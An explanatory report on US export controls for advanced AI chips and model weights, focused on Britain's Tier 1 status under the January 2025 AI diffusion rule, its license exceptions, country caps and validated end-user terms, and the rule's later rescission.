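# Britain's Tier 1 status under the 2025 US AI diffusion rule and its rescission

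## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and where Britain stood before 2025

The AI diffusion rule was a United States export regulation that, for the first time, required a license to ship advanced AI chips to any country. It exempted buyers in 18 partner countries, including the United Kingdom, from this requirement, and commentators came to call this group Tier 1. The Biden administration published the rule, titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a new regulation repealed it on 19 November 2026.

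Companies install AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the chips in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and British data centers import them. Before January 2025, a British-owned company could import them without an American license, which is the baseline for judging what Tier 1 gave Britain. However, American law could still apply to the chips in Britain even when it imposed no requirements on the buyer.

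### Why American law follows a chip to Britain

The United States controls exports of civilian goods with possible military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the country to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing.

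The act lets BIS move quickly. BIS issued its main chip controls as interim final rules, which take legal effect before the public has commented. Companies complained about this after the first round of controls. In the preamble to the second round, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Britain had no treaty guaranteeing its access to chips, so that access depended on the wording of regulations that BIS could rewrite in weeks.

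The EAR apply to goods wherever they go and whoever holds them. They cover the export of an item from the United States, its "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and its "transfer (in-country)", meaning a change of user or use within one foreign country. So a London company that imports American-origin servers and later sells them to a firm in Manchester has made a transfer under US law. The seller usually needs no license for such a sale, but does need one if BIS restricts the buyer.

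Many Nvidia chips reach the customer without ever entering the United States. To control them, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which subjects an item made abroad to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Almost all advanced chips meet that description, since chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes this dependence and adds that BIS's use of these rules has arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States. Each version of the rule applies only to specified products, and only when specified destinations or buyers are involved.

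Once an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled good an Export Control Classification Number. The most powerful AI chips are under 3A090, and computers that contain them are under 4A090 or a handful of related entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its guide to the list that each entry has a heading, the license requirements, the available license exceptions and the list of items. The exporter then compares the license requirements with the country of destination. If a license is required, the exporter looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying as long as the shipment meets stated conditions. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS, which publishes in advance how it will treat applications. A "presumption of approval" means that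 the applicant can expect to receive a license, while a "presumption of denial" means that it can generally expect a refusal.

This process treats countries differently according to lists called country groups. The D groups cover destinations of concern to the US government: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and about twenty others. The A groups cover partners, and most of these groups are based on membership of international export control bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which contains the lists, places Britain in every group from A:1 to A:5, along with Sweden, Switzerland and Türkiye. For chips, the relevant A group is A:5, which has about three dozen countries.

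The EAR also contain a headquarters test, which considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, regardless of where the chips will be located. Without it, a Chinese company could easily get around a check on the destination by opening an office in London and buying the chips there.

### Total processing performance, and what one H100 counts for

BIS had to define an "advanced" chip without naming products, since manufacturers would simply rename or trim them. Since October 2023 its main yardstick has been total processing performance (TPP):

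TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C). AI models consist mostly of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their scores are added together.

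Nvidia rates the version of the H100 for large servers at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia's brochures often list speeds twice as high because they assume "sparse" data, with many zeros that the chip can skip, but BIS counts only the speed on dense data. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster reported a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is also about 15,800 per chip.

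A million TPP is about 63 H100s. Newer chips use up an allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 scores around 36,000 TPP, so a million TPP covers only about 28 of them.

The performance threshold that BIS set in 2023 was far below either chip. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top category, 3A090.a. The rule gives the examples of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits, each of which meets the threshold. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

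BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have got the same computing power by wiring together more small chips, each under the limit. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the top category if its performance density is 5.92 or more. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat weaker on these two measures.

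### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They created the 3A090 and 4A090 entries and required a license to export such items to China. BIS said it was concerned that China would use AI models trained on these chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance. In January 2023 it extended the controls to Macau, a Chinese territory that the Export Administration Regulations treat as a separate destination, because of the risk that goods would pass through it to the mainland. Exports to all other countries, including Britain, still needed no license under these provisions.

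The second round of controls took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS had concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those above them, so it changed the measures it used to decide which chips to control. Because it had also concluded that chips were reaching China through other countries, it extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or a second partner group, A:6. This brought in Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS promised a presumption of approval for most of the newly listed countries, because it wanted to see where the chips were going more than it wanted to stop them. For China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, the presumption was denial.

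The same rule introduced the headquarters test for AI chips. A shipment to a country outside the three D groups needed a license if the exporter knew that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data center abroad, and stated that the requirement also applied to destinations in A:5. Corrections from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified that the limits on license exceptions apply to such companies "wherever located".

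### Britain's position before January 2025

The 2023 rule's license requirement for advanced chips, in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, covers countries in the three D groups unless they are also in one of the two partner groups. Britain was in none of the D groups, and its place in A:5 would have exempted it even if it had been. A British-owned company could therefore have any number of H100s shipped from the United States to a data center in Britain without applying for a license or qualifying for a license exception.

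Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Britain were even less restricted. The 2023 version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applied when a chip was going to a listed D-group destination, when it was going into equipment bound for one, or when it was going to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chip was sent. A sale from a Taiwanese factory to a British firm for use in Britain met none of these conditions, so that rule, as written, did not bring the chip under American jurisdiction.

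Later editions of section 742.6 are worded differently. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of the section as it stood in June 2026, requires a license for the top category of chips "to or within any destination worldwide". That wording comes from the AI diffusion rule and stayed in print long after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, so it doesn't show what the rules were in 2024.

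The table shows how the 2023 rule treated different buyers of a data center chip like the H100.

| Buyer and place of installation | License needed? | How BIS would treat an application |
|---|---|---|
| British-owned company, in Britain | No | No application needed |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company, in Britain | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| British-owned company, in a listed D:1 or D:4 country such as the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Presumption of approval |
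| Any company, in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The second row is the main exception to Britain's freedom, and it could apply to companies with no obvious link to China. Gibson Dunn's list of D:5 countries as of January 2025 includes Cyprus, a European Union member where many holding companies are based. As the rule was worded, a London data center business with a Cypriot parent needed a license.

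Britain was also subject to limits that applied to every country. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a license for goods others can buy freely, and it bars exports for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction. A British buyer needed the same license as an American exporter to send chips on to a D-group country.

An older control, which long predated the concern with AI, required a license on national security grounds for complete high-performance computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of general computing speed. License Exception APP, named after that measure (Adjusted Peak Performance), covered such machines when they went to Britain. In 2024 an export rule linked to AUKUS, the defense pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, removed many general license requirements of this sort for Britain. *Conforming and Clarifying Changes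 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) adjusted Britain's entry in the country chart of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Equipment with built-in encryption had separate controls and its own license exception, ENC. These controls were not much of an obstacle for an ordinary British buyer, though the exporting company still had to complete the paperwork correctly.

That last burden was perhaps the most real. After the 2022 rule, one company told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the controls, and that cautious firms would "over-comply" by refusing legal sales. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand them, but it simplified the rule. In 2024, a supplier might well have hesitated to sell to a British start-up with complicated ownership, even though the sale was legal.

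The 2023 rule restricted exports only to countries that the United States considered a risk, so this freedom was hardly a favor to a close ally. Brazil and Malaysia were also outside the three D groups, and their companies could import H100s on much the same terms as British ones.

### Diversion, and data centers in third countries

When export controls cover only listed countries, buyers in those countries can route purchases through any other country. In 2023, BIS cited what it called credible open-source reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China. It responded with the longer list of countries and the headquarters test. Both checks depended on the exporter knowing who the real buyer was, and a front company with a local owner on paper could pass them. In January 2025, BIS was still saying, in a passage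 that Gibson Dunn quoted, that Chinese firms were using subsidiaries "in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to get chips.

Renting was harder to deal with because it needed no deception. A company in Shenzhen can rent H100s in Malaysia or Britain and train a model on them over the internet, without ever buying or receiving a chip. The only export is the original shipment to the data center's owner, which meets the headquarters test if the owner is headquartered outside country group D:5. BIS saw the gap in 2023 and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules for checking their customers' identities. According to Gibson Dunn, the controls made renting more attractive, as did the cost and trouble of assembling large clusters of chips through intermediaries.

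BIS reversed the order of the rule instead of adding more countries to the list as each new route came to light. As Morrison Foerster described the January 2025 regulation, it imposed a license requirement on the whole world and then made exceptions for transactions with a low risk of diversion. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presented those exceptions as a way to ease shipments to destinations that raise no security concerns. No rule had previously required British buyers to have permission, but they would now depend on an exception and its conditions.

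## The January 2025 rule and its three tiers of countries

With its 2022 and 2023 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from particular countries. The AI diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips in almost any country. In the preamble to the rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials reasoned that developers need large clusters of these chips to train the most advanced AI models, so a government that decides where the clusters go can also slow the models' spread. Much of the rule therefore concerns how many chips a given buyer in a given country could have.

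### A license for every destination

BIS first required a license to ship any chip in the top category, 3A090.a, or any computer containing one, to any buyer in any country. It then lifted or eased the requirement for most of them. The law firm King & Spalding called these exceptions "off-ramps" in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

The 2023 foreign direct product rule did not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to British firms, so a worldwide license requirement alone would not have covered them either. BIS replaced that rule's list of D-group countries with the word "worldwide". Under the new wording, a British order needed a license or an exception even if the goods never passed through the United States.

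The new tiers did not apply to all chip exports. Chips in the weaker category, 3A090.b, remained under the old list of D-group countries. Powerful chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as graphics cards for gaming, could go anywhere outside the embargoed countries under an older license exception, which BIS widened. To limit the damage to supply chains, BIS also added License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing), which let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models.

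The rule's treatment of ordinary data center chips depended on where the buyer would install them and where the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. Commentators called the rule's new list of favored destinations Tier 1, the existing list of embargoed destinations Tier 3, and all other destinations Tier 2.

### The administration's reasons

BIS feared that advanced models would help people with little expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and that hostile governments would use them for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It argued that the rule should cover the whole world because every export of such models, or of the chips used to make them, added to the risk of theft or diversion. BIS saw some risk even in exports to vetted buyers in allied countries that had strong export controls of their own.

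BIS's reasons for allowing most shipments were partly economic. It expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and thought they could do so only with large quantities of chips or access to the best models. It also expected American developers to need large clusters abroad and places to store their models near foreign customers.

Officials outside BIS put more weight on where the AI industry would be located. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, while spreading American AI globally. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". These aims are in tension because a country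 that can't buy enough American chips has a reason to look for other suppliers. The caps and exceptions were an attempt to set export quantities that would meet both aims.

BIS also wanted the largest clusters and newest models to spread abroad in stages, so that the government would have time to study the risks of each generation before it became widespread.

### The 18 partners and how Washington chose them

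The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the favored destinations. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. Another six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The United States is also listed, bringing the total to 19. Its inclusion mattered because the exception for partners had a headquarters test, which the London subsidiary of an American cloud company would otherwise have failed.

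A company both located and headquartered in the listed places could receive any number of chips under License Exception AIA if it met certain conditions, chiefly signing an undertaking about how it would use the chips and who else could have them. The White House slightly overstated this when it told the public that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18.

BIS gave two criteria for the list. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. In its discussion of model weights, BIS instead described the second criterion in terms of activities with significant economic benefits. It published no assessment of individual countries alongside the rule, so a government left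 off the list could not tell which criterion it had failed.

Britain's inclusion seems easy to explain on either version. All members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were on the list. The rest of the list is harder to explain. It included Taiwan and Ireland, which have no defense treaty with the United States, but omitted Poland, a NATO member, as well as Israel, Switzerland and Singapore.

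Good standing in the export control system wasn't enough either. Switzerland, like Britain, was in country group A:5, BIS's existing list of close partners, but was left off the new list. Industry probably mattered, since Taiwan makes the chips, the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories depend on, and Ireland hosts large data centers for American companies. But that is a guess from the names on the list, because BIS did not explain its choices.

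The list also divided the European Union. Ten members were partners, 16 were in the middle group, and Cyprus, as a D:5 country, was among the embargoed countries. Goods move freely inside the EU's single market, but under the EAR a shipment of H100s from Germany to Poland is a reexport, and the new rule would have required a license or an exception for it. Governments excluded from the partner group soon protested.

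The rule provided no procedure for joining the 18 countries. Paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 was for countries whose governments gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips, but being listed there only raised a country's cap. It still listed no countries in the version of 25 February 2025.

### The embargoed countries

BIS kept its strict existing controls for Macau and the countries in group D:5. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes that these controls included the headquarters test. A Chinese company's British subsidiary therefore still faced a presumption of denial and could not use the new exception for small orders.

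### The middle group and its caps

Every other country was in the middle group, from Poland and Switzerland to India, Brazil and the Gulf states. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) put the number at about 120. BIS gave no figure in the rule. The estimate of 120 looks low, because subtracting the partners, the United States and some two dozen embargoed countries from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves about 150.

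License Exception LPP (Low Processing Performance) let a buyer there get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a license. That is 1,700 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, which BIS considered far too few to train the most advanced models. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

To use the LPP exception, the buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Orders of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, required advance notice. The exporter also had to sell directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, which would have been awkward for a university that gets its servers from a reseller. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for this exception, especially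 those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

Larger orders needed a license, and here the country cap applied. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in a country reached 790 million TPP, and refuse applications after that. Dividing by the H100's score gives the figure in the White House's summary:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

The cap covered the three years from 2025 to 2027 combined. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward it, and chips that broke, got lost or left the country stopped counting. Every country had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license no more chips than Malta.

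The rule allowed a country's cap to be raised by "up to 100%", to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s, if its government assured Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning the other country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

To stop companies from reserving part of a cap for chips they might never buy, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licenses to one year instead of the usual four. It planned to publish a running total for each country.

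The table converts the main limits for the middle group into H100s and newer B200s, which would use up a cap more than twice as fast. The last four rows cover national validated end users, a type of approved operator that had its own allowance.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
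| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The three-year cap of 50,000 advanced chips for a middle-group country limited large purchases by companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not vetted. A country could have more chips than that, because orders under the small-order exception did not count toward the cap, and neither did chips for validated end users, as BIS confirmed on its information page. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying 1,700 H100s, would have matched the three-year cap in a single year without using any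 of it.

### Two kinds of validated end user

BIS had opened its validated end user program to data centers in October 2024. A company that passed a security review could then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The AI diffusion rule split the program into a universal and a national authorization.

The universal one was for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return they had to respect limits on where they put their computing power:

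- at least 75% in the United States and the partner countries
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group
- for American companies, at least 50% in the United States itself

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country in that group, such as the United Arab Emirates. Those 70,000 would have exceeded the Emirates' entire country cap. A British operator with the same number of chips would have faced the 75% and 7% limits, but would not have had to put any chips in the United States.

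The percentages applied to all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A company that wanted to expand in the Gulf therefore had to keep building in the United States or partner countries. It also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center.

Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for the national authorization, but each authorization covered only one country. Several companies could be approved for the same country, each with its own full allowance. The allowance started at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s and grew every quarter to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS had estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require over those years, and it set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate.

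The text is unclear on whether a national applicant also needed its government's cooperation. BIS wrote in one place that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status, but in another it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards based largely on those for sensitive US government cloud systems. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to screen staff for past work with the governments, militaries or intelligence services of embargoed countries, and to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. National applicants also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that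 the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

An approved operator still needed further permission from BIS to train, in a middle-group country, a model above the rule's threshold for model weights. It could run such models for customers there and fine-tune them within limits.

### The control on closed model weights

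The rule controlled the weights of the most advanced models as well as chips. It placed them under a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, the first time BIS had controlled model weights. BIS was concerned about theft, because training a model can take months and thousands of chips, but a thief who gets the weights can copy them in moments and then remove the developer's safeguards.

The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS chose this measure because, for a given model design, more computation generally produces a more capable model, though it acknowledged that better measures might emerge. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 1,700 chips would need nearly five years to reach the threshold, while 50,000 would need about two months. A middle-group country that put its whole cap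 into one cluster could therefore have trained a model above the threshold. BIS was relying on frontier models having become more advanced by then.

The control applied only to closed weights, meaning those the developer had not published. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that no one would have reason to steal it. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

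The rule's treatment of controlled model weights depended on whether a company was from one of the 18 partner countries. Developers could send the weights to companies from these countries under License Exception AIA, and those companies could also store them in middle-tier countries if the facility met the security standards. BIS would presume denial of license applications for companies from elsewhere. These restrictions did not apply to customers who only used a model over the internet, so a firm in Mumbai could still pay to query a model whose weights it was not allowed to hold.

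A second new foreign direct product rule extended the control to foreign developers' models, bringing weights under the EAR if a developer produced them outside the United States on controlled chips. If a British laboratory had trained a closed model above the threshold in Britain on Nvidia hardware, it would have needed an American license or exception to send the weights to anyone outside Britain.

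### In effect from January, binding from May

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and made it effective the same day, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and the deadline for the data center security standards was 15 January 2026. Goods already in transit on 15 May could still be delivered under the old terms until 16 June.

Companies could use the new exceptions and authorizations from the effective date. BIS also intended to count licensed chips against the country caps from the start, though it gave that date as the effective date in the rule and as 1 January on its information page. No one had to do anything differently during those four months, so a British company could go on importing H100s as it had in 2024.

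BIS said it had delayed compliance because the worldwide requirements were new and the industry was changing quickly, and it invited comments until the compliance date. The official record of the rule shows 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced under the new administration that it would not enforce the rule.

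## What Tier 1 status gave Britain and what it required

License Exception AIA was the main legal provision behind Britain's Tier 1 status. No British company had to rely on it, but the eCFR's copy of section 740.27 of the EAR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, still contained its full terms on 7 August 2026.

### The terms of License Exception AIA

A buyer qualified if it was located in a listed country and both it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in listed countries. The countries could differ, so a London company with a Japanese parent would have qualified.

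Under the exception, the buyer was whoever owned the chips. In many data centers, one company owns the building, another owns the servers and a third rents computing time on them. A British company that owned the servers would not have been disqualified just because its landlord was Singaporean.

Before the first delivery, the exporter had to give the buyer the chips' classification number and get a signed certificate back. In the certificate the buyer promised not to pass the chips to users or uses that the EAR prohibit, which was already the law. It also accepted two new limits:

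- It could not sell or hand over the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the listed countries.
- It could not rent the chips to such outsiders for training a closed model above the 10^26 threshold.

BIS could authorize exceptions to either limit. One certificate also covered later shipments, as long as the exporter told the buyer in writing (an email was enough) each time that it was shipping under AIA.

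For chips leaving the United States, the exporter also had to enter a new code in the government's electronic export filing system. *New BIS License Types C73* (2025) announced the code on 28 January 2025 and listed Britain among the destinations the system would accept with it. The filing system was therefore set up for Tier 1 shipments within about two weeks of the rule's publication.

The text is untidy on whether BIS would see the certificates. The opening paragraph of the exception has the exporter submit every one of them. The reporting paragraph limits this to buyers receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, and in the preamble the Bureau of Industry and Security described the duty as applying to "certain large orders", so the narrower reading is probably right. In chips:

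253,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 16,000 H100s

A buyer would have reached the reporting threshold at about 7,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The exception set no period for adding up purchases, whereas the small-order exception for other countries reset every calendar year. A British buyer could keep buying after crossing the threshold, but BIS would know who it was.

A second rule, published a day after the first, added a condition about who had designed the chip. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the chips most relevant to data centers qualified for AIA only if they came from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. BIS wanted to stop chip factories from relying on designers who might misdescribe a chip to get around the controls. The condition posed no problem for buyers of Nvidia chips. A British chip designer could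 count as authorized because Britain is in country groups A:1 and A:5, but it would have had to apply for approved status by 13 April 2026 or risk losing its authorized status.

The limit on renting did not stop a British cloud company from renting H100s to a firm in Brazil or India to run models or train ordinary ones. Training a controlled model takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or more than nine months on 10,000 chips. Few customers order that much computing time, and a cloud company would notice one that did.

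The limit on resale also covered transfers inside Britain, so a London bank would have needed permission from BIS to sell surplus servers to the British subsidiary of a Swiss company.

### A university, a Gulf-owned data center and a site in Malaysia

Isambard-AI, the national AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, illustrates how the exception would have treated a British university. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining a general-purpose processor with a chip of the same generation and TPP as the H100. Together they total about 86 million TPP, a third of the reporting line. The university is located and headquartered in Britain, so it would have signed one certificate and received a notice with each delivery. The supplier would not have had to send the certificate to BIS, at least on the narrower reading.

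The promises would hardly have affected research. A visiting team from Zurich could have used the machine for almost anything, because training a model above the threshold would have taken all 5,448 chips about a year and a half. The resale limit would have mattered if the university wanted to sell the parts to a dealer in Poland at the end of the machine's life.

The outcome is very different if a British data center's parent company is in the Gulf or Singapore. Suppose an Emirati group's London subsidiary orders 10,000 H100s for a site in England. In 2024 it would have needed no license. Under the AI diffusion rule, it fails the headquarters test for AIA. It can take 1,700 chips a year under the small-order exception, less whatever the group has ordered elsewhere, and needs a license for the rest.

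It is hard to say how BIS would have treated that application, because two paragraphs of the rule fit the case. In the full text, published in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the first paragraph sets a presumption of approval for shipments to or within a listed country, whoever the buyer is. The next applies the country caps to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered outside the listed countries.

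Law firms disagreed about whether a company in a Tier 1 country got Tier 1 treatment if its parent was based outside Tier 1. Perkins Coie wrote that the presumption of approval covered every export to a Tier 1 country, whereas Gibson Dunn wrote that a company with such a parent would not fall within Tier 1. Perkins Coie's reading seems better, because BIS counted chips against the cap of the country it licensed them to, and Britain had no cap.

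Even so, Freshfields warned clients in *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025) that it was unclear how BIS would implement them. An investor choosing between sites would have had to account for that uncertainty.

There would have been no doubt about a company with a Chinese parent, because BIS still presumed denial. That part of the headquarters test remained in force after the tiers ended. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming the license requirement for companies with parents in Macau or the embargoed countries, wherever the companies are located.

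The third buyer is a British-owned company building in Malaysia. It needed no license in 2024. The AIA exception covered chips only for buyers located in a listed country, so it would not have helped. This buyer too could have used the small-order exception for 1,700 H100s a year. A clause in that exception favored it slightly, because a company from a listed country that owned chips someone else would operate could count them against the operator's allowance instead of its own.

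A company headquartered in Britain would have needed a license or validated status to build a larger site in a country with a cap. Its license application would have had a presumption of approval, which also covered companies headquartered in listed countries such as Britain. But the rule did not specify whether the chips would have counted against the destination country's cap.

### Validated status for British companies

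The 7% limit on any one middle-group country made universal validated status much less useful to a small British operator than to a large one. A British company with 20,000 H100s at home could have put only about 1,500 in Malaysia:

1,500 ÷ (20,000 + 1,500) ≈ 7%

That is fewer than the small-order exception allowed anyone in a year. To put 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, the company would have needed about 143,000 worldwide. American cloud companies operate at that scale, but probably no British one did in early 2025.

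The national authorization would have suited a British company better because it had no percentage limits and started at 40,000 H100s, but the company would have needed one for each country.

Under both kinds of status, an assessor accredited by the US government's cloud security program had to certify the company's data centers every year. The company had to report its chips at each site to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and open them to audits. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to follow American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology, even if none of them was American. A British company building only in Britain could avoid these requirements by using AIA.

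BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days "as appropriate". For a British company with plans in several countries, one approval would have been simpler than separate licenses, particularly in the Gulf, where it had needed a license since 2023.

### Access to controlled model weights

AIA also let British companies receive controlled model weights, on different conditions from those for chips. The buyer did not have to sign a certificate, but the weights had to be stored in a facility that met American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. As worded, this requirement applied to facilities in Britain as well as in middle-group countries.

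British laboratories also got an exemption for their staff. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country. A London laboratory that let an Indian researcher work with controlled weights might therefore have needed a license. BIS exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed countries. This helped laboratories that recruit internationally, although the same rule had created the need for the exemption.

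None of this had immediate value. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the computation used for the most advanced models of the time, and concluded that the rule would not affect existing models.

### "Almost unrestricted access"

Gibson Dunn wrote that the listed countries "retain almost unrestricted access" to controlled chips, and similar phrases became the usual shorthand for Tier 1. The description is fair for chips that a British-owned company bought for use in Britain, since there was no limit on quantity and little paperwork. As "retain" implies, British companies already had this access before the rule.

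The rule required a license or an exception for exports of data center chips, although exports to most countries had previously needed neither. Some accounts at the time gave the opposite impression, including one from the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, a British trade body, which told its members that the rule would "expand the list of countries that can be exported to without a licence".

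The table compares the two sets of rules for transactions involving H100s or similar chips, and for model weights.

| Transaction | Before the AI diffusion rule | Under the AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| British-owned company buys 5,000 H100s for Britain | No license | No license, but a certificate and shipment notices |
| British-owned company buys 20,000 H100s for Britain | No license | As above, and the exporter sends BIS the certificate |
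| Emirati-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Britain | No license | License or validated status for most of the order |
| Chinese-owned company buys H100s for Britain | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| British-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Malaysia | No license | License or validated status for most of the order |
| British-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for the United Arab Emirates | License, presumption of approval | License or validated status for most of the order |
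| British company sells used H100s to a Swiss-owned firm in Britain | No license | Permission from BIS |
| British cloud company rents out H100s to train a controlled model for an Indian firm | No license | Permission from BIS |
| American developer sends a British company controlled weights | No license under an AI-specific control | No license if the storage meets security standards |

No row shows a British buyer moving from a license requirement to free access. The closest case is the Emirates, where small orders no longer needed a license and a large operator could have replaced individual licenses with a single approval, although the validated end user program was already open to data centers.

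BIS wrote in the preamble that the rule made "minimal changes" for the listed destinations. Britain's gain was therefore relative. Its companies kept, with conditions, what companies in Poland, Brazil and Malaysia were about to lose.

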